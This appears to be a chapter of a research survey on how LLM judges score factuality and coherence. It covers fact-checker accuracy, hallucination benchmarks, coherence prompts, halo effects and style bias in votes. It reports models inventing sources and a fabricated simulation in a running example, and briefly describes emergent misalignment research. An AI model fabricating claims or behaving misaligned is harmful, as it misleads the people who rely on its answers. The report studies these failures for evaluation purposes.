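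In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) looked at which claims the judges get wrong. They took 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media, collected two model answers to each, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They also marked whether the claim directly answered the question or only added related information. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim that calls are free is a direct answer, while a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is additional.

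Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on these than on the rest. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy (74.6%), but it scored 67.0% on direct answers and 77.0% on the rest. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower overall (74.1%) but higher on direct answers (70.7%).

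This adds to the problem of counting every claim equally. If the pattern holds for technical questions, a checker is more likely to misjudge the figure of 1,900 than the supporting details. Giving important claims more weight would then make the score depend more on the verdicts the checker is most likely to get wrong.

The same study separates models' ability to read evidence from their ability to find it. Niwa and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels so that the rarer ones count as much as the common one. Random guessing scores 0.313.

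| What the model saw besides the claim | Range of scores for the six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.444–0.600 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.691–0.770 |
| Extracts from up to ten candidate pages, including that passage | 0.458–0.705 |

The models looked about equally good when they were given the deciding passage, but the gap between the best and the worst tripled when they had to pick it out from other pages. Automatic factuality scores usually come from the harder situation, in which a system searches the web and has to decide which results matter. A checker's accuracy on hand-picked passages is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work with web search.

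The four smaller models were much worse at judging claims when they also saw the whole answer around each claim. One of them labelled 54% of the claims as supported when it saw each claim with only the passage that decides it, and 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer. Although instructed to judge only the claim, it seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence. The extra context affected the two commercial models much less.

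A correct label can also become wrong over time, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a company changes its policy. Niwa and colleagues recorded a reference date for every label and gave it to the models. This changed the scores of three models significantly and had little effect on the other three.

### Comparing whole answers

Some evaluators ask a judge which of two answers is better instead of checking individual claims. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when the judge has an expert-checked reference answer. The benchmark has 1,618 questions in English and Chinese and 7,323 pairs of answers. Annotators used the reference to decide which answer in each pair was more factual and complete, or declared a tie.

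None of the 17 automatic methods came close to human performance. Annotators with doctorates chose the right option 79.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for the best automatic method, OpenAI's o1-mini, and 47.7% for always choosing the longer answer. The methods were especially bad at recognising ties. GPT-4o, the best of the language models at this, identified only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. The other models nearly always picked one answer, even where people saw no real difference.

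These figures may understate how well judges perform in current practice. The judges are old, and newer ones might do considerably better. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult pairs: human answers with similar votes or marks, and answers from models of similar strength. Judges would probably do better on pairs with a clear winner. But developers often compare two versions of one model whose answers differ only slightly, and the hard pairs are a realistic test of that.

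### What happens when a model follows the judge's advice

A wrong verdict does more damage when a system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using a judge's feedback, then checked the revisions automatically instead of asking another judge. The tasks were following instructions about an answer's form and content, answering factual questions, and solving arithmetic problems. For comparison, they also had models revise with either no feedback or the automatic checker's verdict.

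| Feedback before one revision | Instructions followed | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise" and nothing else | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Automatic checker's verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge's feedback lowered the score on all three tasks, although the loss on arithmetic could be due to chance. On the instructions task, the models fixed about as many failures with the feedback as without it (90 compared with 98), but they broke 331 requirements they had previously met, compared with 56 without it. In a smaller sample, the share of instructions followed fell with each round of feedback, from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

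The blind judge in the instruction test saw neither the instructions nor the user's request, which made its job unusually hard. In a follow-up, the researchers showed it the request but hid the detailed requirements, as might happen if a company kept them in a separate system prompt, and the score still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the blind judge lacked only the source, which is common in practice, but its feedback did about as much harm as telling the model to revise without feedback.

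Arithmetic is the task closest to the sample-size calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw both the problem and the solution, but only about 20% of its criticisms were correct. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it as the informed judge, the feedback raised the score by about 6 points. A judge therefore needs to see the evidence, but that may not be enough. A weak judge shown the formula and the inputs could still give bad advice about the 1,900.

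These results matter for systems such as FactCorrector, which rewrites the claims that its checker rejects. The checker uses retrieved evidence, but if the search returns the wrong page, a rewrite can replace a true claim with a false one, and precision as measured by the same checker may then rise.

### What models score now depends on the questions

Published factuality figures for strong models range from almost no errors to errors in most claims. Part of this range comes from the choice of prompts. On *FACTORY* (2025), a collection of difficult prompts verified by people, about 40% of the claims in models' answers were not factual, compared with about 10% on other prompt sets.

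The contrast is even greater for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models can reach an error rate of around 1% without searching the web on LongFact, whose prompts cover well-documented subjects. On the HalluHard benchmark, GPT-5 had an error rate of 71.8%.

HalluHard has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Many concern details that rarely appear online. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. For every topic except programming, a judge opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

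This rule is stricter than checking whether a claim is true. In one example, a model cites a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark and says that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A true claim would also fail if the model cited the wrong source for it. Part of the gap between 1% and 71.8% therefore comes from the stricter rule, and the rest from harder questions and longer conversations.

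| Hallucination rate | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search changes which model looks better. GPT-5.2 has the lower average rate without search, but Claude does with it. Search also helps much more with some subjects than with others. It cut Claude's rate on medical guidelines by about two-thirds, but GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Claude's on programming went up slightly.

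Search mostly solves the problem of invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. Claims that the cited source did not support remained more common, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 improved less because of its choice of sources. It more often found research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages.

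Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the subjects that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there became narrower.

The judge is fairly reliable by the standards of this field. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours independently checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads only search snippets. This is a small sample from one subject, but errors of this size could not explain rates of 30% or 60%.

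The table describes the models of early 2026, which are no longer the strongest. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead the general index published in October by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models. Newer models may well do better on HalluHard, since hallucination rates on it fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

A more recent figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions maintained by Artificial Analysis that a model can decline to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in the results of November 7, 2026, Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

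Rates on the earlier version of this test were far higher and varied widely. A blog post from June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), lists 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the difference from November may be because Artificial Analysis changed the questions for the new version, removing those that had become too easy or were public, correcting faulty ones and adding others.

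### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon (4.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 with web search (30.2%) are percentages of different things, so we can't conclude from them that Gemini is about seven times as reliable.

AA-Omniscience divides the number of questions a model got wrong by the number it either got wrong or declined to answer. As arrowtsx.dev explains, DeepSeek's 94% means that when the model could not work out an answer, it admitted this only about 6% of the time. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

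Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, is 10/40, or 25%. An improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined, so it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, even though it makes the same number of mistakes.

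Conversely, a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. This is why the 45% threshold matters for Gemini 4 Carbon, and why Artificial Analysis counts accuracy separately from hallucination in its index and gives accuracy twice the weight. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions.

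For law, research and medicine, HalluHard checks up to five cited claims from each answer and reports the share that fail. For programming, it reports the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. This second rate rises with the number of packages, imports and calls in each answer. If an answer contains ten function calls and each has an independent 3% chance of being invented, about 26% of such answers will contain at least one invented call. The averages in the table combine three rates per claim with one rate per answer, so they are useful for comparing models on HalluHard but don't give the probability that any particular claim is wrong.

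These rules would give the sample-size answer very different error rates if it correctly cited a textbook for each of its seven looked-up facts and cited nothing else.

| Rule | What counts as an error | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims, as in FACTORY | A claim that is not factual | 12 claims | 17% |
| HalluHard's rule for law, research and medicine | A cited claim that its source does not support | 7 cited claims | 0% |
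| A whole-answer rule like HalluHard's for programming, applied to any false claim | An answer with at least one error | 1 answer | 100% |
| AA-Omniscience's rule, applied to the required sample size | A wrong final answer | 1 question not answered correctly | 100% |

The 0% depends partly on how the benchmark defines hallucination. Fan, Delsad and colleagues class a mistake such as 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination, and argue that evaluators should measure the two separately. A low hallucination rate on their benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model's calculations are correct.

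## How is coherence scored, and does the score stay separate from factuality?

A coherence score is easy to produce because the judge needs no outside evidence, but deciding what to measure is harder. Researchers have tracked how people and things recur across sentences, asked human raters, prompted LLM judges, and compared whole collections of text.

### From recurring entities to LLM judges

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata published an influential early method, the entity grid, in 2008. The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person or thing the text mentions). Each cell records whether the entity is the sentence's subject, is its object, has some other role, or is absent. Coherent texts tend to keep a few entities in prominent positions from one sentence to the next. A model can learn these patterns by comparing original texts with copies whose sentences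 are shuffled.

The sample-size answer would probably score well on this measure because it repeatedly mentions the users, the test and the conversion rates. Replacing 1,900 with 3,840 would not change the grid.

Human raters can also take account of meaning. SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, became a standard source of human ratings. *WIDAR* (2022) describes it as containing 1,600 summaries, 16 for each of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and agreement with the article.

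Fabbri and colleagues tested older automatic measures against the expert ratings, and the measures did badly on coherence. The researchers compared each measure's ranking of the summarisation systems with the experts' ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. One version of ROUGE reached 0.71 for agreement with the article, but no measure exceeded 0.40 for coherence.

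G-Eval, a method from 2023, scores text with a prompted language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it works. The evaluator names a quality such as coherence, and the model writes a list of steps for judging it. The model then receives these steps with the text and gives a score from 1 to 5. The resulting scores match human ratings better than those from simply asking for a score, especially for coherence.

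### From a rubric to a number

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or number. When an LLM judge is about to write its score, an evaluator can read the probabilities of all five scores and average them, instead of taking only the score that the judge writes:

score = [1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)] / [P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5)]

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge rates a travel blog post, assigning about 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The most likely score is 3, but the weighted average is 3.38. Another post with 99% probability on 3 would also get a 3, so whole-number scores would hide the difference between the two posts.

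The division corrects for any probability the judge gives to words that are not scores. If the judge gave 54% to a score of 5, 36% to a score of 4 and 10% to other words, the result would be 4.6 with the division and 4.14 without it. Wang and colleagues criticise G-Eval for omitting this step, although the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes it.

The same averaging works on longer scales. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, for an average of 34. Wang and colleagues have the judge use a 100-point scale, then convert the average back to five points. When they tested this on ratings of overall quality, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the scores disagreed with the judge's direct comparison of two answers in 14.9% of pairs, down from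 23.3%.

Averaging makes a score more precise, but it cannot correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. That 219-point gap would be almost a full point on a scale from 1 to 5. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on the same essays.

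These scores were for whole essays, but a coherence score from a prompted judge probably has the same weakness, so it may fall from 4.5 to 4.0 only because someone updated the judge.

### The same answer under different prompts

The wording of the prompt also matters, because researchers use "coherence" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues ask for a coherence score from 1 to 5 based on "logical flow, clarity of structure, consistency of argumentation", organisation and readability. Their separate factuality prompt covers the correctness of information and the accuracy of data. It includes no source to check against, so it is used by a blind judge.

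Research on emergent misalignment uses a very different prompt. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. To separate harmful answers from gibberish, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, have a judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They count an answer as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

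In this prompt, a score of 0 means the text is not even valid English, 50 means the model is rambling, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and its answer "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". But the prompt also tells the judge not to assess correctness, and adds that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reproduces the same prompt.

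The two instructions conflict if "hallucination" has its usual meaning of an invented claim. They make more sense if it means content so out of place that it shows confusion. The ambiguity matters little for discarding gibberish, because the cutoff is 50. It would matter much more to someone who used the prompt to grade technical answers, most of which would score near 100.

Other definitions are narrower. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) uses a prompt about whether a summary is well organised and its sentences build on each other. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), the sentences must "fit together and sound natural", which is close to fluency. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) defines coherence as relevance to and consistency with the conversation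 so far.

The table gives plausible scores for the sample-size answer, based on the wording of four of these prompts. The scores depend on whether the judge multiplies out the formula and finds that it gives 3,840.

| Prompt | Main test of coherence | Judge does not do the calculation | Judge does the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1–5 | Flow, structure and consistent argument | 5 | 3 or 4 |
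| Rao and colleagues, 0–100 | Understanding, with no sign of confusion | 95–100 | 70–100 |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, 1–5 | Sentences that build on each other | 5 | 5 |
| *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation*, 1–5 | Consistency with the conversation | 5 | 5 |

The invented simulation would not lower any of these scores, because the claim fits smoothly into the text.

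### Flow, order and contradiction

These prompts mix three properties that can vary separately: local flow (how well each sentence follows from the one before), global order (whether the parts of the whole text come in a sensible sequence), and freedom from self-contradiction. The sample-size answer has good local flow and a sensible order, from the test to the formula, the result and the advice. But it contradicts itself, because its inputs and its result cannot all be right.

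A recent method shows how differently measures respond to the three. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. CHORD puts each text into a prompt that asks a language model to sum up the text in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. It then takes the model's internal state just before the word would appear, a list of 5,120 numbers for each text, and does not use the word itself.

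CHORD then measures how similar these lists are within each collection and between the two. The distance is large when texts are more similar to others in their own collection than to those in the other. To test the method, the researchers damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways and also made harmless paraphrases. They report each distance relative to the normal variation between samples of human text, so a value near 0 means no unusual difference. For comparison, the table includes perplexity, an older measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

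| Change to the passages | CHORD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 25.6 | 0.8 |
| A sentence that contradicts another | 84.3 | 1.1 |
| Broken transitions | 331 | 0.5 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 358 | 7.4 |
| Sentences from unrelated documents | 1,082 | 35.9 |

CHORD distinguished all nine kinds of heavy damage from paraphrasing, but its score changed much less for contradictions and reversed causes than for disorder. Perplexity barely changed for either, because a contradictory sentence can be ordinary English. CHORD was also less sensitive to contradictions when it used smaller language models. The contradiction in the sample-size answer would be even harder to detect, since it appears only after some arithmetic.

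CHORD also gives only one number for a whole collection, so it can help compare models but cannot identify an individual bad answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues warn that coherence does not imply factual accuracy.

Coherence and factuality overlap when an answer contradicts itself, because at least one of the conflicting claims must be false. A reader may not be able to tell from the text alone which claim is wrong. In the sample-size answer, a reader who noticed the conflict would still have to check the formula, the inputs and the multiplication.

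The reverse doesn't hold, because a consistent answer can be entirely wrong. Suppose the answer's formula used the average of the two variances instead of their sum. It would then give 7.84 × 0.0978 / 0.0004, or 1,917, so "about 1,900" would follow from it. Removing the contradiction could raise the coherence score, but the formula would now be false too, and factual precision would fall from ten of twelve claims to nine, or 75%.

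### Do judges confuse the criteria?

A clear definition of coherence helps only if the judge applies it. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate the SummEval summaries. For most pairs of qualities, its scores correlated with each other much more strongly than the experts' scores did. Its ratings of one quality sometimes matched the experts' ratings of another quality better than their ratings of the same one.

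To find out why, they read about 300 papers and wrote clear definitions of 11 common qualities. They designed 18 changes to a text, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. GPT-4 applied the changes to 1,000 short texts, and 40 annotators reviewed a sample to decide which qualities each change should affect. If a judge keeps the criteria separate, swapping sentences should lower its coherence score, but adding a claim that conflicts with the source should not.

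GPT-3.5 did almost the opposite. The table gives the average fall in three of its scores, on a five-point scale.

| Change to the text | Coherence | Fluency | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Wrong connectives, such as a misplaced "therefore" | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.68 |

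The conflicting facts lowered the coherence score about 19 times as much as the swapped sentences did. This judge's coherence score was therefore largely a second measure of agreement with the source, though it was also somewhat sensitive to spelling.

More detailed definitions barely changed how the scores behaved, and telling the model to consider only the given criterion brought small and unstable improvements. The pattern persisted even when the prompt gave no criterion, which suggests that the model applied a default standard of quality whatever the instructions. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage, but worse at ignoring damage that should not have affected the score.

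These models are now old, and the texts were short summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. The numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for current judges of long technical answers. They do show a risk that a test of agreement with human ratings can miss. If an informed judge sees a reference answer of 3,840, it may mark down the coherence of an answer that gives 1,900 even where the text is perfectly consistent. The two scores would then agree because the judge had counted one error twice. (Confusion in the other direction, where good writing raises the factuality score, is a separate problem.)

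People confuse criteria too, particularly without training. When the SummEval experts rated the "camera camera camera" summary, their average scores for different qualities were up to 3.3 points apart, while the crowdworkers' averages for all four qualities fell between 2.8 and 3.2. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that annotators using the same four criteria agreed hardly more than chance would predict, and it kept only coherence and consistency.

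Inconsistent instructions make the problem worse. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used SummEval to test LLM judges and found three different instructions for fluency, one of which didn't define it. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. The original raters also compared five summaries at once, while the judges rated them one at a time or in pairs.

### How large is the halo in newer judges?

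Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. Sunkavalli measured this effect in the August 2026 audit of 12 essay judges, including Claude models up to Opus 4.6. Each judge scored the Portuguese essays on five writing skills.

The raw correlation between scores for two skills is a poor measure of halo, because good writers tend to do well on several skills at once and the scores would correlate even if the rater were perfect. These correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges. To separate halo from real ability, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the skill's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction, and residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different skills.

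Suppose a model predicts that an answer should get 4 for both coherence and factuality, but the judge gives it 4.6 and 4.5. For a second answer, the model predicts 3 for both and the judge gives 2.5 and 2.6. The residuals, or the judge's scores minus the predicted ones, are +0.6 and +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 and −0.4 for the second. If the two residuals rose and fell together over many answers, the judge's general impression of each answer would probably be affecting both scores.

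The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. This average is clearly higher than the residual halo of trained human raters on one set of English essays (0.00 to 0.07) and about the same as on another (0.26).

But the comparison mixed two languages and two sets of writing skills. So Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits the human raters used, and analysed all the scores together.

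| English essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The human figures were much higher than in the first analysis, even though the same raters' scores were used, because residuals depend on which other scores are in the statistical model. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable. Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question open until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

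Scoring each skill in a separate request reduced the halo in five of six cheaper judges and roughly halved the median across the six, from 0.31 to 0.16. This is an easy improvement for anyone who asks for coherence and factuality in the same prompt, but it may not be enough, since GPT-3.5 confused the criteria in the 2024 study even though it rated one quality at a time. The audit also did not score factuality, so it does not directly estimate how much a judge's assessment of coherence affects its factuality score.

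### When most answers score near the top

Coherence and fluency scores also become less useful as models improve. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied text simplification in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*. They had four Llama 3 models of different sizes rewrite 260 difficult sentences in plainer language, and LLM judges rated the results. They note that the best models rarely write disfluent text, so fluency scores are little help in telling which output is better.

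The bunching of scores depended on the judge's prompt. With a single example in the prompt, one judge gave 4 out of 5 to a large share of the outputs, and its scores correlated at only 0.34 with the size of the model that wrote the outputs. With several examples, the scores spread out and the correlation rose to 0.63. Asking the judge to explain its score lowered the average for the largest model from nearly perfect to 4.52, which left some room for a better model to score higher.

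Liu, Nam and colleagues prefer a single overall rating to separate ones for fluency, meaning and simplicity, partly because judges agreed slightly more on the overall rating than on meaning or simplicity. A single rating may suit short simplified sentences, but in a technical answer it would let good style make up for a wrong number.

The ceiling is easy to see with three versions of the sample-size answer: the original, one with no sample size or simulation, and one with the correct figure and no simulation. A current model could write all three well, and a judge that didn't check the arithmetic could give each of them 5 for coherence. A finer scale would not help, because the judge would have noticed no difference to report. (Bunched scores also affect any correlation between coherence and factuality.)

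When answers are this well written, detecting self-contradiction is probably the most useful thing a coherence score can still do, but few coherence prompts include an instruction for the judge to redo calculations.

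## Why does polished writing pass for correct writing?

Readers who can't check a claim have to judge it by other signs, such as how easily it reads. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. (It describes the reader's experience, whereas a fluency score rates the sentences, though clear sentences usually make reading easier.) Schwarz (2018) explains that people judge truth partly by this experience and are more likely to accept a statement that is easy to process. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) describes the same effect for statements that are easy to perceive, citing experiments from as early as 1977. Repeating a statement has a similar effect, because familiar information takes less effort to process.

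Trusting what reads easily is reasonable if true statements tend to be easier to read than false ones. Bayes' rule gives the amount of weight that ease deserves:

odds that an easy passage is true = prior odds × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

People who misunderstand a subject often write about it badly. Suppose, then, that 80% of correct technical passages written by people are easy to read, but only 40% of incorrect ones are. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a passage is correct should move to 67% on finding it easy to read, because correct passages are twice as likely to be easy to read. Now suppose that a language model writes 95% of its correct passages and 95% of its incorrect ones in clear prose. The reader should then stay at 50%, because clear prose is equally likely either way. These percentages are invented, but they show how treating readability as a sign of correctness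 can work for human writing and fail for a model's. In the sample-size answer, "about 1,900 users per group" is as easy to read as "about 3,840" would have been.

### What human raters reward

Xu and colleagues' experts, who made 260 judgements and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, mentioned factuality more often than WebGPT's crowdworkers did. But in both groups, ease of understanding most often decided which answer they chose.

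The two groups differed more in their other criteria. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' 50 justifications and 6 of the crowdworkers' 50. The crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific details, which a person can assess without knowing the subject. The groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a much larger set of ratings, which other researchers had collected in late 2023. In that project, 1,396 people asked chatbots questions and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening question. Before starting, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Factuality had an average importance rating of 88.7 out of 100, one of the highest. The survey didn't ask about length.

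Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, adjusted for the model that wrote them, and found that length had the strongest association with the 29,347 ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the question and 1.93 for lists and headings.

Length was also the strongest correlate of perceived factuality. After each conversation, participants rated how "factual and informative" their preferred answer was, among other qualities. Each standard deviation of extra length relative to rival answers was associated with a rating about 0.09 standard deviations higher. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with the rating (0.01), though it might seem a better sign of factual content.

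These associations are small, and the survey item combines two qualities. Longer answers are often more informative, so participants may have been right to rate them higher. The median answer was also only 57 words long, and people may read a long technical answer differently.

A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even if each of its claims is just as reliable. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has a 35% chance of containing no mistakes, and an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance. The longer answer may deserve more credit for completeness, but its expected precision, the share of its claims that are true, is still 90%.

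Votes between pairs of answers show a similar pattern. Compar:IA is a French government website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. About 127,000 of those votes had all the necessary measurements. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other, after adjusting for the models and the other features. The last column converts this into the chance that the answer with more of the feature wins when the two are otherwise evenly matched.

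| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists (not statistically significant) | +1.7% | 50.4% |

None of these differences would decide many votes alone, but a model that favours bold text and long answers has a small advantage in many comparisons. Bold text mattered less when people voted later in a conversation. In an analysis of formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning a vote by 30.1% after a single question and by 7.4% after several. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully or ask different kinds of questions.

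### Bias or fair credit?

Readers are partly right to give credit for formatting and length. Headings help them find a step in the argument, bold text can pick out the recommended sample size, and a longer answer may cover more of what they need. But the same features can win votes for an answer whose content is no better. In the sample-size answer, putting "1,900" in bold would draw the manager's attention to the wrong figure.

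Style control is a statistical method for estimating how models would rank if their answers had the same style. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each feature:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here Δ₁ is how much more of the first feature A's answer has than B's, in standard deviations, and γ₁ is that feature's weight. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. A regression on the votes estimates all the strengths and weights together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

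Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B and always uses one standard deviation more bold text. Without style control, the difference in strength is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. When Zilinskas and colleagues included only formatting features, bold text raised the odds by 19%, a weight of ln(1.19), or 0.17. Subtracting this leaves a difference of about 0.03, so we would expect A to win only 50.7% of votes if both models used equal amounts of bold text.

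Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, whose answers are more concise, rose 43.

But style control can't show whether the advantage it removes was undeserved. Suppose voters paid no attention to bold text, but answers with more of it also tended to be more accurate. The regression would still give bold text a positive weight, because it would help to predict the winner. Roughly speaking:

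γ = s + q

In this equation, s is the feature's own influence on voters and q is the influence of any unmeasured quality that comes with it. A weight of 0.17 could be all s, all q or any mixture, and the votes would look the same. Style control removes a bias if the weight is all s, but penalises models for writing better answers if it is all q.

With this method, it is also hard to separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Headings raised the odds by 22.3% when they were the only feature in the regression, but by 9.1% when the regression included the other kinds of formatting.

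Outside benchmarks might help settle the matter, since removing a bias should bring a ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven measures of ability they used, but each drop could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

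The findings on length and formatting so far are all correlational. To learn whether style itself changes a verdict, researchers have to vary the style while keeping the content as constant as they can.

### Confident wording and missed errors

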